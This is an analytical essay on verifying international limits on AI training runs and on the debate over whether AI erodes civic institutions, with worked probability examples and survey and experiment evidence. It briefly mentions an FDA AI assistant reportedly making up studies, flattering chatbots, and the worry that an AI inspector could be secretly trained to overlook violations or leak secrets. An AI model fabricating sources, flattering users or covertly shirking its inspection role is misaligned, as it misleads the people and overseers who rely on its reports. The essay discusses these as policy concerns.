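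*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were working on, and developers would keep evidence of how they trained it. Inspectors would then compare the records from a sample of chips with the developers' evidence. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile unregistered chips.

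Inspecting a random sample of chips works well against large violations. If a secret run uses 10% of the chips in a data centre and inspectors examine 30 at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one chip from the run. If the run uses only 1%, the chance is 26%. The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that the inspectors know about every data centre.

Progress that does not need more chips is much harder to detect. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run under a fixed limit can achieve as much as one eight times its size could at the start. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly for it to remain effective, and they would have to agree on how fast methods were improving, which each would prefer to keep secret.

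The proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one would also be difficult to check from outside, because an agent doing research uses the same kind of chips as an agent serving customers. An evaluator inside the company could check which models its researchers use and talk to staff. This is a strong argument for Amodei's first step, but that step works best among companies in one country. China and the United States would be unlikely to give each other's inspectors such access to their leading companies, because the inspectors might pass on what they learned.

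Amodei notes that the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a smaller step than agreeing to slow development. A hotline can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it depends on what each side chooses to report.

Employees are another source of information. If 200 people know about a secret violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The July letter suggests that many employees would want an agreement to succeed, although whistleblowing is more dangerous in some countries than in others. AI may weaken this safeguard. If agents do most of the research and only 20 people know about the violation, the chance that someone reports it falls to 18%.

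### AI as an inspector and negotiator

AI could also make agreements easier to keep by going through satellite images, electricity data and chip records faster than human inspectors can. There is good evidence that such software can help monitor a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors, and its analysts must separate possible explosions from earthquakes and noise. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) tested a statistical system for inferring where signals came from. The system missed about 60% fewer seismic events than the automated system in use at the time, and it found some that human analysts had missed.

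A similar improvement would greatly help an agreement on AI. If inspectors notice 25% of violations and software cuts the number they miss by 60%, they will notice 70%, just short of the 75% needed when T is 9. But an explosion shakes the ground whether or not a state wants it to, while a developer can try to hide a training run by splitting it up or describing it as something else.

False alarms would also be a problem. If software checks 200 sites a week and wrongly reports a violation at 1% of them, it produces two false reports a week. A government that retaliates against each one will soon destroy the agreement, so people would still have to investigate each report before any government responds.

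An AI inspector might check whether companies kept to an agreed limit without exposing their secrets. It could examine a company's code and records, report only whether the company had complied, and then be deleted along with any data it had kept. Each side would need to be sure that the other had not trained the inspector to overlook violations or leak secrets, which is difficult when the companies that could build it are the ones it would inspect. Rival states do not seem to have tried this.

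AI systems have been used in negotiations, but few of these negotiations resembled treaty talks. The Habermas Machine helped groups of citizens find statements they could accept, but nobody had to carry them out. Meta's Cicero negotiates in writing with human players of the board game Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. But it was bargaining to win, and the game has no way to enforce a promise.

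Better negotiators would help where states fail to notice a deal that would benefit both. In Fearon's example, both states already know which division would leave them better off than a war, so a mediator would not help by pointing it out. They would still need a way to slow the shift in power or to punish the rising state for breaking its word.

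## The argument that AI destroys civic institutions

People who cannot enforce a promise themselves often rely on institutions to enforce it, or at least to find out who broke it. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI is destroying these institutions from the inside. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. The essay, published in the UC Law Journal in 2026, reports no experiment or new data, so its conclusion depends on whether each step of the argument holds.

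### Institutions and affordances

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as law or medicine. They class courts and hospitals as organisations, where people put these norms into practice. Most people would call a court an institution too, but the difference rarely affects the argument.

Institutions help people cooperate by turning small contributions into strong incentives. Suppose 1,000 traders could each gain $500 by breaking a contract. Few would resist forever, but most would pay $5 a year towards a court. The $5,000 pays for someone who can make contract-breakers compensate their victims, so the traders can do business with strangers.

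The traders will accept the court's rulings only if they think it is competent and fair. Hartzog and Silbey therefore say that institutions need a clear purpose, expertise, independence and a hierarchy in which someone is responsible for each decision. Institutions also need to adapt, as the American charity March of Dimes did when it turned to preventing birth defects after a vaccine had largely defeated polio, its original target.

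An affordance is a use that an object's design encourages but does not force. A coffee mug is designed for drinking, but many people keep pens in one.

With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Complex societies cooperate through civic institutions.
2. Institutions last only if they maintain expertise, make decisions that people can question, and bring people into contact with each other.
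3. The design of AI systems invites people to hand over the work that maintains all three.
4. People short of time or money will accept the invitation, whatever the rules say.
5. Institutions weakened in this way can no longer adapt, so they lose public support and collapse.

### Three charges against AI

Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise, and that it harms an institution whether its answers are right or wrong. When the answers are right, employees get less practice and newcomers no longer learn the job from the people they replace. When they are wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, reported that the agency's AI assistant made up studies.

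That does not follow, because a tool can have both drawbacks and still be worth using. If it saves 40 minutes on each of ten files and one mistake takes an hour to fix, the staff still save 340 minutes, some of which they could spend training newcomers. The essay also claims that AI rarely produces original ideas because it depends on existing data. Later evidence weakens this claim, as AI tools have since found serious flaws in curl that its maintainers had missed.

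Another charge is that AI removes chances to question or object to decisions. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the treatment now costs more. Somebody chose the rule behind the rejection, but patients and staff cannot debate it if they cannot see it. AI also has no job or reputation to risk by objecting to a bad order. Hartzog and Silbey contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch caused by a system error. Petrov's case is a good argument for letting people overrule machines but a weaker one against using machines at all, since the warning system stayed in place and a person still made the decision.

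Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. They draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of generalised reciprocity, which means helping someone without expecting that person to return the favour, in the belief that somebody else will help later. People learn this trust through ordinary dealings with shopkeepers, neighbours and fellow committee members. If AI agents do the shopping and chatbots answer the questions, people have fewer chances to learn it, and flattering chatbots may leave them less used to disagreement.

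### A tax bill that nobody can explain

In one of the essay's examples, the US tax office demands $100,000 from a taxpayer, who objects and learns that a new AI system has been finding many such debts. Officials do not know exactly how the system arrived at the figure, but they assume it is unbiased and makes no calculation errors.

Suppose a tax office adopts an AI system because it can check more returns than people can. Its auditors then examine fewer returns themselves, and new auditors never learn how. By the time a taxpayer complains about a bill, nobody in the office can tell whether the system made a mistake, or whether a neighbour with the same income would get the same bill. Hartzog and Silbey regard a tax demand that officials cannot check as an arbitrary use of power.

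They say less about how an arbitrary bill leads people to stop cooperating, but the earlier calculation for tax cheating can fill the gap. Suppose a false return saves $350, and anyone the office accuses has to pay $700, whether guilty or not. The office accuses cheats with probability q and honest taxpayers with probability w. Cheating is worthwhile if

350 − 700(q − w) > m,

where m is the moral cost of cheating in dollars. The fine deters people only to the extent that cheats are more likely to pay it than honest taxpayers are.

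A taxpayer with a moral cost of $250 cheats only if cheating is worth more than that. If the tax office catches 2% of cheats and accuses nobody else, cheating is worth $336, so the taxpayer cheats. If an AI system raises the catch rate to 20%, cheating is worth $210, and the taxpayer files an honest return. But if the system also accuses 15% of honest taxpayers, cheating is worth $315, and the taxpayer cheats again, even though the office now catches ten times the share of cheats.

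Appeals can lower w if officials can find out what went wrong. If they can't, resentment may also lower m, because cheating an unfair office feels less wrong.

Much depends on how the office uses the system. It could let the AI choose which returns to examine, and require an auditor to check each case and give reasons for the bill. The auditors would then keep their skills, and taxpayers could dispute the bill with a person.

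### Damage or a death sentence

The tax example supports the moderate conclusion that careless use of AI damages institutions. Andrews and McCants (2026) take a similar position on criminal law in *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*. They think AI is already eroding the human judgment that legitimate legal action requires, but can still be a helpful tool for prosecutors.

The claim that AI destroys civic institutions also requires that the harm follows from AI's design, whatever rules people set for its use, and that institutions cannot adapt in time.

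Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that public bodies should use AI only where a person remains accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and it does not undermine the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations weaken such rules when people want to make money or finish quickly, and that nobody has the willpower to resist shortcuts indefinitely. They expect AI to do harm "even in its most optimal deployments". According to Hendrix's (2026) summary of their view in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, AI usually does this damage while working exactly as intended.

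But willpower and money are matters of incentives, and rules can change incentives. If courts cancelled every tax bill that came without written reasons, the tax office would have a strong incentive to give reasons, however tempting it was to leave them out.

The essay itself calls for outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, and predicts collapse if no rules limit AI's spread. If rules can prevent the collapse, AI's design alone does not cause it. This leaves the moderate conclusion and a pessimistic forecast that governments will not act. That forecast may well be right, but it is a claim about politics rather than AI's design.

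The essay also covers chatbots, facial recognition and automated content moderation, which differ greatly in design. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the essay warmly but wants the word "Generative" in its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches, not all possible AI. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the tension between the essay's sweeping diagnosis and its more modest remedies, as well as the case for building AI tools for particular institutions. If such tools do less damage than general chatbots, institutions can limit the harm by being careful about what they buy.

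In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) argues that no design can guarantee that an information system will serve collective goals, because human behaviour determines a technology's effects. By the same reasoning, a badly designed system will not necessarily have bad effects.

### Perlman's response

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he mainly objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to compare institutions that use AI with ideal institutions, with open deliberation in government and free inquiry at universities, though real institutions often fall short of this. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman thinks they should have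 examined how serious these problems are and when AI might reduce them.

His example is legal help. *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (Horwitz 2026, Jotwell) quotes him as saying that comparing imperfect AI assistance with a competent lawyer is different from comparing it with no assistance at all. The second comparison applies to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

Suppose 100 tenants have good cases against their landlords. Ten have lawyers, and eight of those win. Of the other 90, nine win. If AI raises the success rate of tenants without lawyers from 10% to 30%, 27 of them win, and the total rises from 17 to 35. Even if half of the tenants with lawyers use AI instead, about 32 win. In this example, the court gets more cases right even though AI is much worse than a lawyer.

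Perlman thinks the view that AI is a death sentence for civic institutions and the opposite, utopian view both oversimplify. He recommends "calibration", which means looking at each use of AI in real institutions and asking how to get the most benefit with the least harm.

He discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped draft the response, although he says he conceived nearly all its points. Horwitz adds that Suffolk has embraced AI enthusiastically. Neither fact makes the objection wrong. In June, TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reported that the dean had shared a complete law review article that Claude Fable 5 wrote in less than an hour from a single prompt. The example could support either side, because producing articles this quickly may free scholars for harder work but could also leave journal editors, like curl's volunteers, with far more to read than they can check.

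Horwitz, also a legal scholar, finds the objection valid but somewhat beside the point. He suggests that Perlman is weighing harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as calling for precaution against a catastrophic and irreversible loss. Precaution makes sense if the loss would be irreversible, but that is hard to establish for skills, which an organisation can usually rebuild as long as some people still have them.

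Horwitz concedes that respect for hierarchy and institutional roles had faded before chatbots arrived. In 2020, for example, reporters at the New York Times revolted against the head of its opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz compares AI to fuel poured on a house already on fire. Putnam dates the decline of American community life to the 1960s. A further fall in trust since 2022 would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

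Hartzog and Silbey do not seem to have published a reply to Perlman. They revised the essay in June 2026, after his response, and its abstract still calls AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions.

### Expertise: a chatbot and a tutor

The best evidence on expertise comes from schools. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. A second used a version with safeguards, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All three groups later took an exam without AI. The table compares the two AI groups with the third.

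| Tool | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% better | about the same |

Students performed better with the plain chatbot but learned less, as Hartzog and Silbey fear. The tutor avoided most of this harm with a similar underlying model, which counts against the premise that AI does damage however it is used. This only partly answers their argument, because a school can choose the tool for its lessons but can't stop students from using a plain chatbot at home.

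In an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States, Contractor and Reyes found that AI improved learning, partly because students spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

These experiments measured what individual students learned, but an institution's expertise also depends on how it passes knowledge on. Suppose a tax office has 20 experienced auditors, two of whom retire each year, and it stops training replacements because AI does the routine work. After five years only ten are left, even if none of them has lost any skill. An experiment on individuals would not detect this loss. It could also find a loss of skill that the office avoids in practice, for example by making every new auditor work without AI for the first year.

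### Decisions: courts with more people and fewer lawyers

As an example of AI's effect on decisions, Hartzog and Silbey cite a case in the Netherlands, where an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents receiving welfare of fraud and left them without recourse. The harm was great, but it is hard to tell how much of it the software caused, because Dutch officials also demanded full repayment even for small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, but this accountability came far too late for many families.

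In American federal courts, the share of filings by people without a lawyer rose from 11% to 17% between 2020 and 2025, according to a working paper by Shah and Levy. They ran detection software on 1,600 such filings and found that AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. They conclude that AI is driving the increase, either because people sue who otherwise would not have or because people go without a lawyer they would have hired. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* examines the working paper critically.

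AI-written filings are too few to explain the whole increase. Of every 100 filings in 2025, 17 came from people without lawyers. If 18% of those contained AI text, that is about three filings. Even if all three people would otherwise have hired a lawyer or not sued, the share without lawyers would still have been about 14%, well above the 11% in 2020. However, the software may miss some AI text, and people may ask a chatbot whether to sue and then write the complaint themselves.

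The Georgetown response raises other doubts. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. A similar rise followed the financial crisis, from 10% of filings in 2008 to 14% in 2012. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for their detection software did not include legal texts.

People without lawyers also did better than before ChatGPT, losing 6% less and settling 3% more. AI may not be the reason, but the figures don't suggest that it has filled the courts with hopeless cases. They are also little evidence for or against the charge that judges and officials hand their decisions to AI, because a court can receive many AI-written complaints and still have a judge read each one and explain the ruling.

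### Isolation: students and their teachers

The evidence on isolation is weaker, because it consists mostly of what people say they feel. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 report on American schools by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation. Half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. In the same report, 47% of teachers and 50% of parents worried that AI was weakening connections between students.

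The students described their own experience, so their answers are more informative than the adults' worries. But the survey did not compare their classes with similar ones that did not use AI, and it did not measure whether students helped each other less or took less part in school life. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a survey in which 42% of workers who received careless AI-written work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. This finding is more directly about cooperation, although the carelessness may have caused the distrust more than the AI did.

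Neither survey shows an institution failing because its members have lost touch. Researchers could test whether this happens by introducing AI in randomly chosen schools and recording, over several years, how many students join clubs, tutor younger students or report bullying.

### Whether institutions can adapt

Hartzog and Silbey describe the ability to adapt as the great strength of institutions, but they argue that AI weakens this ability. People cannot improve a rule they no longer understand or organise to change it if they rarely meet. An institution therefore has to respond quickly, while it still has enough people who know how it works.

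One of the essay's footnotes describes a successful response. When companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that they trained students to use them, universities built free public databases instead, and several still run. But the schools had time to do this, and the databases did not do the students' thinking for them. The computer science conference that now requires a video with every paper adapted more quickly, though it is too early to know how well its rules work.

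Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, expects AI to let many more people pursue valid claims, and fears that the courts will be unable to handle them. Courts have responded to heavy caseloads in the past by narrowing people's rights. Arbel proposes that they adopt AI tools instead. Hartzog and Silbey would see this as more of the harm AI does to institutions. But they would have to explain why using AI to sort documents, while judges still decide cases and give reasons, is worse than turning people away. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, considers overworked courts and falling public confidence a greater worry than AI.

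Much also depends on whether cheaper legal work helps anyone. A report on the legal industry from AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between producing more legal documents and getting clients the results they want. If both sides in a dispute use AI to write ten times as many pages, neither gains and the judge has more to read. According to the report, AI is likely to spread slowly through legal practice, and the outcome could differ greatly depending on how institutions respond. Hartzog and Silbey cite Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* to support their argument, but the two computer scientists do not treat the outcome as determined by the technology.

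An institution can also survive but serve people less well. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger expects universities to outlast AI but warns that people may not like what they become. A university could keep enrolling students and awarding degrees after its students had stopped writing essays and its teachers had stopped reading them. Employers would then have less reason to trust its degrees.
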